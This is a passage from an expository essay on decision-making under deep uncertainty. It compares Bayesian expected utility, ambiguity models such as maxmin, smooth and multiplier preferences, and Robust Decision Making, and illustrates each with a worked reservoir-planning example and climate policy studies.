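The others are more technical. One requires that the states can be divided into pieces as improbable as anyone likes. A table with three columns doesn't meet this requirement, but an analyst can fix that by adding the outcomes of a coin that someone could toss any number of times.

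Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a utility function and exactly one probability distribution over the states of the world. Pawitan and Lee conclude that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat every uncertainty as ordinary probability, whether it concerns a fair coin or an election.

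The result is powerful because the axioms require so much of the planner. The reservoir table contains eight different costs, so there are 8³ = 512 ways to assign a cost to each of the three states. Savage's planner must be able to rank all 512, including an imaginary plan that costs 120 million if the river stays the same and 10 million if it shifts. Such a ranking already reveals a great deal about how likely the planner thinks Shifted is. If the planner can rank only the three real plans, the first axiom is violated and the theorem does not apply.

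The probabilities in the theorem also need not match a person's actual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that someone's preferences might satisfy the axioms and still have little to do with what that person believes, though it describes real beliefs as the best explanation of such preferences.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, reached a similar conclusion without any axioms about belief. A plan is *admissible* if no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. His complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible plan is best for some probability distribution over the states. A planner who ignores probabilities but avoids inadmissible plans will therefore choose a plan that a Bayesian could also have chosen.

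Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, note that simple geometry is enough to prove this when the number of states is finite. With only the states Same and Shifted, each plan can be plotted with its cost in Same on the horizontal axis and its cost in Shifted on the vertical one. Keep is at (10, 120), Expandable at (20, 80) and Large at (50, 60). If the city may also choose between plans at random, its average costs can lie anywhere on the straight lines between these points. The admissible choices form the lower-left edge of the resulting shape. Every point on that edge has a straight line that touches the shape there without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities. The lines that touch at Expandable correspond to a chance of Shifted between 20 and 60 per cent.

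The proof depends on allowing random choices. Suppose a fourth plan, a pipeline, costs 38 million in Same, 49 million in Drier and 72 million in Shifted. None of the other three plans beats it in every state, and it is the only plan that qualifies if the city wants to spend at most 40 million in Same and at most 75 million in any state. But tossing a fair coin between Expandable and Large would cost 35, 47.5 and 70 million on average, which is less in every state, so the pipeline is inadmissible once coin tosses are allowed. A Bayesian can fairly say that, whatever the probabilities are, either Expandable or Large must have a lower expected cost than the pipeline. However, a city that would never decide by coin toss can choose the pipeline without implicitly assigning any probability to Shifted.

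The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many states, as there are if the river's average flow can take any value. Duanmu and Roy explain that an admissible plan may then not be best for any distribution unless the problem meets strong conditions, such as *compactness* (roughly, a closed and bounded range of states) and costs that vary continuously. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, removed these conditions by allowing probabilities above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Their result still requires the set of choices to include random mixtures.

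A plan can also be best for some probability distribution and still be wasteful. If the city gives Shifted a probability of zero, Keep ties with a badly built version that costs the same in the other two states but 200 million if the river shifts. When the list of states is finite, giving every state a probability above zero rules this out.

### The reservoir with probabilities

Suppose the city's engineers settle on 70 per cent for Same, 25 for Drier and 5 for Shifted. The expected cost of Keep, in millions, is

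0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 120 = 23.

The same sum gives 29.25 for Expandable and 50.5 for Large, so the city should keep its present reservoir.

Nobody can defend exactly 5 per cent, but nobody has to. Let p be the chance of Shifted, and divide the rest between Same and Drier in the same proportion as before, 14 to 5. If the river doesn't shift, Keep then costs 17.9 million on average and Expandable costs 26.6 million. If it does shift, Expandable saves 40 million. The two plans break even when

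(1 − p) × 8.7 = p × 40,

which gives p of about 18 per cent. A similar calculation for Expandable and Large gives about 54 per cent.

| Chance of Shifted | Plan with the lowest expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 18% | Keep |
| About 18% to 54% | Expandable |
| Above about 54% | Large |

This is the most practical part of the Bayesian case, because the engineers only need to decide which band the chance falls in, which is much easier than agreeing on a number. The lower limit is also fairly stable, staying between 11 and 20 per cent however they divide the remaining probability between Same and Drier. The upper limit is less stable and falls to 20 per cent if they give all the remaining probability to Drier.

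Bayesians add that the city can't avoid the question by refusing to give a probability. If it builds Large to guard against the worst case, it makes the same choice as a city that cares only about expected cost and puts the chance of a shift above 54 per cent. If nobody at the water utility would defend such a figure, the decision needs another justification. One might be that very large losses matter more than their cost in money suggests, but a utility function can include that. If the city counts every million above 100 million twice, the cost of 120 million counts as 140 million and the lower limit falls from 18 to about 13 per cent.

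"Any choice implies a probability" is still an overstatement. Choosing Keep is consistent with any chance of a shift below 18 per cent, and the city may have chosen it only because it couldn't borrow the money for anything else. But planners can use the bands to check a decision they have made by some other method.

Probabilities also help the city decide how much to spend on research. With a perfect forecast, it could pick the cheapest plan for each state, and its expected cost under the original probabilities would be 20 million. That is 3 million less than the expected cost of Keep, so no study of the river is worth more than 3 million. If the chance of Shifted were 30 per cent, a perfect forecast would be worth about 12 million.

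### Scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely each was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that any effort to stop global warming has to begin with an estimate of its probability.

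Doss-Gollin's lecture notes on the dispute, *Deep Uncertainty*, give Schneider's reasons for assigning probabilities. Risk combines the size of a harm with its probability, so scenarios without probabilities give users only half of what they need. Users will then supply their own probabilities, and people with an agenda can pick whichever extreme suits them. In 2001 climate modellers who needed a distribution for their projections did so by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Schneider wanted experts to estimate probabilities for every step, from emissions to the carbon cycle, the climate's sensitivity and the damage, and to be open about how uncertain the estimates were. Depending on the assumptions, the chance of more than 3.5°C of warming by 2100 ranged from under 25 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

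Lempert answered that people disagree about such probabilities because they read the evidence differently and have different interests, so a single set of expert estimates is unlikely to make them agree. A policy optimised for one set of estimates may also do badly if those estimates are wrong. Lempert preferred to look for policies that perform reasonably well across many futures, whatever their probabilities.

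Who is right depends partly on whether the disagreement affects the decision. If every estimate of the chance of Shifted were between 25 and 40 per cent, Expandable would have the lowest expected cost at each of them, and the city could build it without the parties agreeing on a probability. But the city's four climate models give estimates from 5 to 30 per cent, on both sides of the 18 per cent limit, so they disagree about which option has the lowest expected cost. Savage's theorem can't settle this because it applies to a single decision maker. Decision theorists have no equally well-founded rule for a group whose members hold different probabilities.

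### Scoring forecasts of one-off events

Some people's degrees of belief about unique events are reliably more accurate than others', which wouldn't happen if such beliefs were mere inventions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a certain date. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many questions, some forecasters consistently beat both that baseline and their rivals.

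One person's forecasts form a group even when the events have little in common, so anyone can check how often the events given a 70 per cent chance happened. This partly answers Knight, who thought that a nearly unique situation leaves a person with only an estimate.

The evidence is much weaker for reservoir planning. The tournament questions mostly concerned events a few months ahead, and forecasters could follow the news and revise their answers. Practice and quick feedback may explain much of the best forecasters' success. A city planning for thirty years gets no such feedback, and a tournament on regime shifts over that period would take decades to score.

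### Numbers that feel arbitrary

Many people asked for the probability of something unfamiliar feel that any answer would be made up. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". A Bayesian passer-by who doesn't know whether these are enzymes or grammatical structures must still have a probability that all cydophines are abordites.

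Answering 50 per cent to everything doesn't work, because the recommendation then depends on how the possibilities are grouped. If the city gives the three columns of the reservoir table equal probabilities, Shifted gets a third and Expandable has the lowest expected cost. But the city could just as well give a shift and no shift a half each, then split "no shift" equally between Same and Drier. Large then has the lowest expected cost, at 55 million against 56.25 million for Expandable, even though the city has learned nothing new about the river.

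Bayesians reply that the starting probability matters less as evidence comes in. Suppose two engineers give a shift probabilities of 1 and 20 per cent. Both expect water restrictions in one year in twenty under the old regime and one year in two after a shift, with each year independent of the others once the regime is known. Each year with restrictions multiplies the odds of a shift by ten. After three such years in a row, the engineers' probabilities of a shift have risen to 91 per cent and over 99 per cent.

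That works because the engineers agree on what a shifted river would look like, which is often in doubt too. It also requires both engineers to start with a probability above zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. And the city has to choose a reservoir before the dry years arrive, when one engineer's probability is still above the 18 per cent limit and the other's is still below it.

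### Catastrophes with fat tails

A harder problem arises when the worst outcomes have no clear limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption society should give up today for one extra unit, guaranteed, in about two centuries. The answer is

β × E[1/C^η],

where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, β is a discount for time, and η (eta) measures how much more an extra unit is worth to people who have less. If η = 2, the unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

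Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If its spread is known, terrible outcomes become improbable faster than they become worse, and the answer is finite. But if people must estimate the spread from limited observations, with a standard prior that favours no particular scale, they should use a distribution with *fatter tails*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly. The value of the extra unit then grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the answer is infinite. No finite amount of data removes the problem, because disasters are too rare for anyone to learn their probability from experience. Weitzman calls this the *dismal theorem*.

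Weitzman adopts the obvious remedy, which is to put a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, which nobody knows even roughly. At one value of this willingness to pay, the floor is 1 per cent of today's consumption, and at ten times that value it is 0.1 per cent. Ignoring discounting, a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the floor adds 1 to the answer in the first case and 100 in the second. Cutting off the tail of the distribution has the same drawback, since the result depends on where the analyst cuts.

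Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman also makes an exception for cases where something limits the total damage. The reservoir example is such a case, because no cost in the table exceeds 120 million. But if that figure is a guess, it deserves as much attention as the probability. With the chance of a shift still at 5 per cent, Expandable becomes cheaper than Keep if a shift would cost the city more than 245 million under Keep.

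Weitzman thought the theorem showed how expected utility already explains why people fear poorly understood dangers more than familiar ones, without a separate principle of ambiguity aversion. He therefore did not see it as a reason to give up expected utility. But the theorem does undermine the hope that a rough probability is always good enough, because decisions about open-ended catastrophes can depend on the part of the distribution that people know least about.

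### Whether reason requires the axioms

Gilboa and colleagues question the theory's foundations. They accept Savage's axioms as attractive rules of consistency, but point out that a person can satisfy them all and still be unreasonable, for instance by being certain that smoking is harmless and never changing that view. They argue that rational beliefs also need evidence, and that sometimes there isn't enough to support any particular probability.

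In one example, they describe a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about whether that country will have them within a year. If war is the better choice at a probability of 90 per cent and peace is better at 20 per cent, they argue, it isn't rational to pick 90 and act as if it were known. Savage himself meant the theory only for limited "small worlds".

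Gilboa and colleagues see two alternatives to inventing a probability. A government can drop the requirement to compare every pair of acts and keep to a default, such as peace, unless it has good reason to change. Or it can keep that requirement, drop the sure-thing principle, and prepare for the worst case, as many people do when they would rather bet on an urn whose contents they know. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither option is perfectly rational, but they argue that inventing a probability isn't either, and that in some situations no perfectly rational choice exists.

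They also find the axioms less convincing when the analyst must construct the states artificially. A president who goes to war never learns what peace would have brought, yet each of Savage's states must specify the outcomes of both. This objection has little force for the reservoir, because the city can measure the river's flow whichever plan it chooses. The lack of evidence about Shifted is a more serious problem. But the two ways of deciding without a probability lead to different plans, since the default is Keep and the worst case favours Large. A Bayesian can fairly ask how the city should choose between them without considering how likely a shift is.

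## The case for using many probability distributions at once

Hydrologists who can't say whether the probability of Shifted is 5 or 25 per cent may still be sure that it isn't 90 per cent, because their evidence rules out some probabilities without singling out one. Economists who take this middle position keep every distribution that the evidence allows and compare how each plan does under all of them. This means giving up Savage's single distribution, and the best-known argument for doing so uses the example of an urn.

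### Ellsberg's urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two, before someone draws a ball at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

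Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that people most often choose red over black in the first pair, and black or yellow over red or yellow in the second. No single distribution fits both choices. Let b be the player's probability for black. Red has probability 1/3, so preferring red to black means that b is less than 1/3. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 and the bet on red or yellow with probability 1 − b, so preferring black or yellow means that b is more than 1/3.

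The choices also break the sure-thing principle. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow, and that payoff shouldn't affect the choice because it is the same for both bets within each pair.

Ellsberg put the problem to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider, because he wasn't interested in careless mistakes. Some changed their answers. Others, including Savage, kept their choices even though they understood that these violated the axioms.

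The statistician Howard Raiffa raised an objection using a coin toss. Suppose heads gives the player the bet on red and tails gives the bet on black or yellow. Someone with the usual preferences should prefer this package to one made from the two rejected bets. But both packages win exactly half the time, whatever the colour of the ball. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. He was right, because the toss cancels out the player's ignorance of the urn. A theory that permits the usual choices therefore has to account for the value of this cancelling.

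### Judging each plan by its worst distribution

The theory that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, does this. The value of an act f is

V(f) = the smallest value, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and C is a set of probability distributions. The decision maker picks the act with the highest V, hence the name *maxmin expected utility*. In the urn, b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow, which gives the usual choices.

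Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act at least as good as another in every state be ranked at least as high. They weaken the standard independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. They require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They add *uncertainty aversion*: anyone indifferent between two acts finds a random mixture of them at least as good. Either the bet on black or the bet on yellow could have no chance of winning, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a one-in-three chance whatever the urn contains.

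They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set C reproduce them through the formula. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Like Savage's theorem, this result is about preferences, and it does not show that C is the set the evidence supports.

Suppose the city's hydrologists agree only that the chance of Shifted is between 1 and 30 per cent, and that Same and Drier split the remaining probability 14 to 5. The table gives expected costs in millions at both ends of that range, and when the city allows every distribution.

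| Plan | Shifted at 1% | Shifted at 30% | Worst of all distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 18.9 | 48.5 | 120 |
| Expandable | 27.1 | 42.6 | 80 |
| Large | 50.1 | 53.0 | 60 |

Expandable has the lowest worst-case expected cost, at 42.6 million, so the city builds it. If the set includes every distribution, the rule becomes Wald's worst-case rule, and the city builds Large.

As in distributionally robust optimisation, only the upper end of the range matters here, so the city acts like a Bayesian who puts the chance of Shifted at 30 per cent. In the urn example, no single distribution would produce the same choices, because the worst mix of balls depends on the bet. The city would plan for 30 per cent even if the hydrologists thought 2 per cent far more plausible.

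Ellsberg had proposed a less extreme rule, which scores each act by

ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the set),

where ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the city's best estimate is 5 per cent, Keep has an expected cost of 23 million under the estimate and 48.5 million at worst, against 29.25 and 42.6 million for Expandable. Keep is the better choice if ρ is above about 0.49. The city then has to decide whether it trusts its estimate about half-way, which is at least a question that its hydrologists can discuss.

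### Giving the distributions weights

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every distribution in the set and not only the worst. Their formula is

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(E_π[u(f)]),

where the sum runs over the distributions π. The weight μ(π) is the decision maker's probability that π is the right distribution, and φ (phi) is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it curves downwards, a bad expected result counts for more than an equally large good one.

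Suppose the city gives equal weight to a 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of Shifted. The average expected cost is 33.7 million for Keep and 34.9 million for Expandable, so a city with a straight-line φ chooses Keep. If the city instead squares each expected cost before averaging, which is one way of giving bad results more weight, the scores are 1,356 for Keep and 1,275 for Expandable, so it chooses Expandable.

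Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin expected utility is the limiting case of their model as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite. They see their model's main advantage as separating beliefs, represented by μ and the set of distributions, from attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ. In the maxmin model, a wider set could mean that the planner knows less or is more cautious. If one official uses a range of 1 to 15 per cent and chooses Keep, and another uses 1 to 30 per cent and chooses Expandable, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the river or about how cautious to be.

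Separating beliefs from attitude requires a second layer of probabilities. A Bayesian will point out that a city with equal weights on 1 and 30 per cent already has a probability for Shifted, 15.5 per cent, and will ask why it doesn't use it. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a guess of 20 per cent that a particular expert is the best informed is much less solid than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and that a person may reasonably be more careful with the guess. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments with urns to dispute that the model separates beliefs from attitude. Klibanoff and colleagues have since answered that their model handles such cases naturally.

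### A penalty for distance from a reference model

A planner may have one good model and no obvious set of rivals to it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, adapt a method from control engineering to this situation. They imagine a malevolent opponent who can replace the planner's reference distribution q with a worse one, p, but pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. In the notation of Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, the value of an act is

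V(f) = the smallest value, over all p, of E_p[u(f)] + λR(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ).

R is the *relative entropy*, which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. Economists call preferences of this form *multiplier preferences*. A small λ (lambda) penalises the opponent only lightly for distorting the model, so it represents a planner who has little trust in the model. An infinite λ represents a planner who trusts it completely.

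The city's reference probabilities are 70, 25 and 5 per cent. Because the table lists costs, the opponent now maximises expected cost minus the penalty. If the city fully trusts the reference, it chooses Keep, at an expected cost of 23 million. With λ = 50 million, the scores are 33.7 for Keep, 32.3 for Expandable and 50.6 for Large, so it chooses Expandable. The opponent raises the chance of Shifted to 28 per cent against Keep but only to 13 per cent against Expandable, because a shift adds more to the cost of Keep. With λ = 10 million, the city builds Large.

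The city did not have to specify a range for Shifted, but it had to choose λ, and a λ of 50 million means little to a water engineer. Hansen and colleagues show that the penalty corresponds to taking all models within a fixed relative entropy of the reference and judging a plan by the worst of them. This connects their approach to maxmin expected utility, with one number, the entropy limit, determining the whole set.

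### A hundred models of the climate and the economy

Some planners have well-supported probabilities for part of a problem and none for the rest. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues treat the two parts differently in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). They use integrated assessment models, which compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming.

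They built 100 model structures by combining published components: five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five formulas for economic damage. Most of the uncertain numbers within each structure have probability distributions. One climate model, for example, comes with 93,995 possible sets of parameters. They did not assign probabilities to the structures themselves.

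For each structure, they computed the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then calculated the *regret* of each of the 100 paths in each of the 100 structures, which is how far the path's expected welfare falls short of that of the best path for that structure. They picked the path whose largest regret was smallest.

That path reaches net zero emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidates reach it later, and 30 per cent only after 2100. A separate policy, which maximises expected welfare with equal probabilities for all the structures, reaches it nearly thirty years after the chosen path. Peak warming under the chosen path averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures. Over all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches up to 5°C.

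Fast cuts do best because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes about four times as much regret, on average, as a shortfall of the same size, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great. The highest regrets come mostly from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. A higher discount rate generally led to slower cuts but did not change the main finding.

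Rennels and colleagues also ranked the paths by average regret, and the winner again reaches zero in 2050, which they take as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret. But ranking by average regret over the 100 structures is the same as ranking by average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each structure is fixed. The average-regret path is therefore also an equal-probability policy, except that it had to be one of the 100 candidates, while the separate equal-probability policy could follow any feasible path. Aversion to regret can't explain the gap of nearly thirty years between the two. That gap must come from the short list of candidates or from the computation, and the same causes may explain some of the gap between the study's headline policy and the equal-probability one.

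The study's policies also never change as people learn, and it largely leaves out climate tipping points, the regime shifts of this subject. Leaving them out could have a large effect. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of such models, reports that including five interacting tipping points raised the initial estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

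### Paying to avoid information

A person who follows the maxmin rule can pay to avoid information. Suppose a player holds the bet on black or yellow, which wins with probability at least 2/3. Someone now offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, to let the player switch from black to red.

If the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, they update every distribution in the set. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the player switches. But switching whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on red or yellow from the start, and the lowest chance of winning that bet is only 1/3. A player who foresees this and values money in proportion to its amount would pay up to $33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid information, because free information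 can't lower expected utility. The problem matters for a plan like Expandable, whose value depends on what the city will decide after it has observed the river for longer.

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified sets of distributions that prevent such reversals. A *rectangular* set contains every combination of a possible probability for the news with a possible probability for what follows it. In the urn, the chance that the ball isn't yellow can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the chance of red after that news. Combining them freely gives red a probability between 1/9 and 1, though the player knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. With this larger set, the player prefers red or yellow from the start and never has to switch. However, the set ignores the one known fact about the mix of colours, and the player no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The set also has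 to match a fixed order of news, and a city can't know in what order it will learn about its river.

The penalty approach has trouble here too. Hansen and Sargent write in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that combining relative entropy with consistency over time "presents challenges". The economist Klaus Nehring rejects the demand for consistency, arguing that robust choice depends on its context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. That is a defensible view of rationality, but a water utility that adopts it still needs some way to keep a later council from undoing a sound plan. One way is to commit to the plan in advance and ignore the temptation to switch. In the player's case, this preserves the 2/3.

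Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment in which even rhesus macaques avoided ambiguous games when playing for juice. Dislike of ambiguity may be widespread, but that doesn't establish whether planners should act on that dislike.

### Who chooses the set

The reservoir decision depends on whether the upper limit of the range is above or below 18 per cent, and the hydrologists may find that limit as hard to defend as a single probability. The results of the climate study similarly depend on which components it includes. One of the five damage formulas produces the persistent losses behind the highest regrets. When extended to 2300, the same formula also gives cold countries such as Mongolia gains of thousands of times their baseline income, so Rennels and colleagues capped the gains at 500 per cent. The cap is a sensible judgment, but a rule based on the largest regret can be very sensitive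 to such judgments.

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed attaching a grade of confidence to each range. The hydrologists might have low confidence that the chance of Shifted is between 5 and 10 per cent, medium confidence in 3 to 20, and high confidence in 1 to 30. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, and so a wider range. The city chooses Keep with the narrowest range and Expandable with either of the others. This improves on a single range because the hydrologists no longer have to decide how cautious the city should be. Someone still has to decide how much confidence a reservoir requires, but elected officials are better placed to do that than to estimate the chance of a shift.

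### Regime shifts and the reference model

Models with many distributions require the modeller to specify which distributions to include, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a potential drawback. They address this by surrounding one reference model with others that are hard to tell apart from it using limited data. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent go further and use statistical detection theory to work out how much error a decision maker should fear, given the historical record.

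This is reasonable if the danger is that the planner has misread the past. Suppose the city's reference model puts the chance of water restrictions at one year in twenty, because its hundred-year record has five years of them. That record is consistent with a true figure of one in fourteen, but not with one in two, which is what the river might produce after a shift. The one-in-two model is also very far from the reference, with almost 200 times as much relative entropy per year as the one-in-fourteen model. If the penalty is strict enough to keep the planner's fears within what the record allows, the imaginary opponent is therefore heavily penalised for choosing a lasting shift of that size. As with sets built from data, a longer record of the old regime leaves the city less prepared for a new one.

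Relative entropy, like some of the distances used to build sets from data, excludes any state to which the reference gives a probability of zero. If Shifted is such a state, the city chooses Keep however little it trusts the model, because Keep is cheapest in both of the other states. Giving Shifted a tiny reference probability barely helps. If that probability is one in 10,000 and λ is 50 million, the opponent can raise the chance of Shifted under Keep only to about 7 in 10,000. Hansen and colleagues note that in the continuous-time version of the theory, the opponent can change a system's average direction but not its volatility. The set would therefore also exclude a river that began to swing more wildly from day to day.

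A planner can avoid this by starting from more than one model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow a set Q of models with scientific reasons behind them, any or all of which may be wrong, and measure the penalty from the nearest one:

V(f) = the smallest value, over all p, of E_p[u(f)] + λ × (the smallest R(p‖q) over all q in Q).

The formula covers doubt about which model in the set is right and doubt about whether the set contains the right model, a distinction that *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) also makes. Suppose the city adds a second model to its old-regime one, in which dry ground sheds less water and Shifted has a 30 per cent chance. With λ at 50 million, the scores become 73.5 for Keep, 49.8 for Expandable and 53.2 for Large, and the city switches from Keep to Expandable. The switch comes entirely from the second model, so the penalty can help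 only if someone has already thought of the shift and modelled it.

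## The case for testing plans across futures without probabilities

The city's engineers can work out what would make each reservoir fail even if the city can't agree on a set of distributions. Lempert and colleagues built their 2003 study on this idea. They start with a plan, search for futures in which it does badly, and only then consider whether those futures matter enough to change the plan. Analysts usually work in the opposite order, predicting the future first and then looking for the plan that suits it best. Researchers at RAND have since developed the plan-first approach into a standard procedure, Robust Decision Making.

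### The argument against relying on predictions

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems such as climate change. On this view, planners should manage uncertainty through their choice of action rather than rely on science to remove it. Supporters argue that predictions make organisations overconfident. They also argue that predictions make a policy easier to attack, because casting doubt on a forecast is simpler than showing that the policy is bad. Finally, they say that analysts who need predictions tend to study whatever they can predict, which may have little to do with whether the plan works.

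In his essay on the Great Acceleration, the rapid growth in human activity since about 1950, Lempert argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable, so experts and decision makers are both "sure to be surprised". *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025) adds that society needs experts more than ever, because intuition alone will fail too. Lempert wants experts to use several models rather than one, and to do the analysis with decision makers and the public.

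The political part of this argument assumes that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. As the example of the city's conflicting climate models showed, that depends on whether their estimates fall on the same side of a break-even point, regardless of the order of the analysis.

### Framing and simulation

The people involved in an analysis first agree on what it should include. Lempert and colleagues sort this into four lists. *Levers* are the available actions, which for the city are the three reservoirs. *Uncertainties* are factors outside the city's control, such as the river's flow and growth in water demand. *Measures* are the standards people use to judge the results, and the utility and the farmers may each have their own. *Relationships* are the models that connect the other three.

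The analysts then run each plan through many futures on a computer. Lempert and colleagues recommend hundreds to millions of runs, each combining one plan with one future. They cite research showing that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three variables and six steps. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible unless current knowledge rules it out, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. If the set of futures is diverse enough to contain something close to what will happen, a conclusion that holds in every simulated future will hold in the real one.

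After a regime shift, that condition is hard to meet. An engineer in Perth who simulated thousands of rainfall patterns using the old relationship between rain and flow would never have produced the loss of inflow that later occurred at the dams. Lempert and colleagues recognise that analysts often need to vary the relationships in a model as well as its numbers, and that this is harder to automate. Analysts who test plans in this way don't need to predict which future will occur, but they still have to predict what each plan would do in each future.

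### Finding the conditions of failure

A city council can make little use of thousands of simulation results unless someone can summarise them. Planners have long used a handful of contrasting scenarios for this purpose, but RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* notes that the choice of scenarios can appear arbitrary or biased. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative, *scenario discovery*, as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

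Suppose the city wants Expandable to cost no more than 80 million. The reservoir table assumes constant water demand, and on that assumption Expandable just stays within the limit if the river shifts. The engineers now vary demand growth too, and simulate 24 futures.

| Loss of river flow | No growth in demand | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
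| 10% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 30% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 40% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The most common tool for describing such failures is the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and cuts a thin slice off one edge, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the box with the highest share of failures. It then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one bad cut does little harm.

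At the start, 8 of the 24 runs are failures, or 33 per cent. The first cut removes the column with no growth in demand, leaving 8 failures in 18 runs, or 44 per cent. No other cut raises the share as much. Removing the top row, for example, would leave 8 failures in 20 runs, or 40 per cent. The second cut removes the column with 10 per cent growth, which takes out one failure but raises the share to 7 in 12, or 58 per cent. The next two cuts remove the rows with losses of 0 and 10 per cent, leaving 7 failures in 8 runs, or 88 per cent.

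The engineers can now tell the council that Expandable fails in most runs where the river loses at least 20 per cent of its flow and demand grows by at least 20 per cent. Analysts judge such a description by its *density*, the share of runs in the box that fail, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that lie in the box. Here both are 7 in 8, or 88 per cent. Removing the row with a 20 per cent loss would raise the density to 100 per cent but lower the coverage to 75 per cent, so the analyst has to decide how far to narrow the box.

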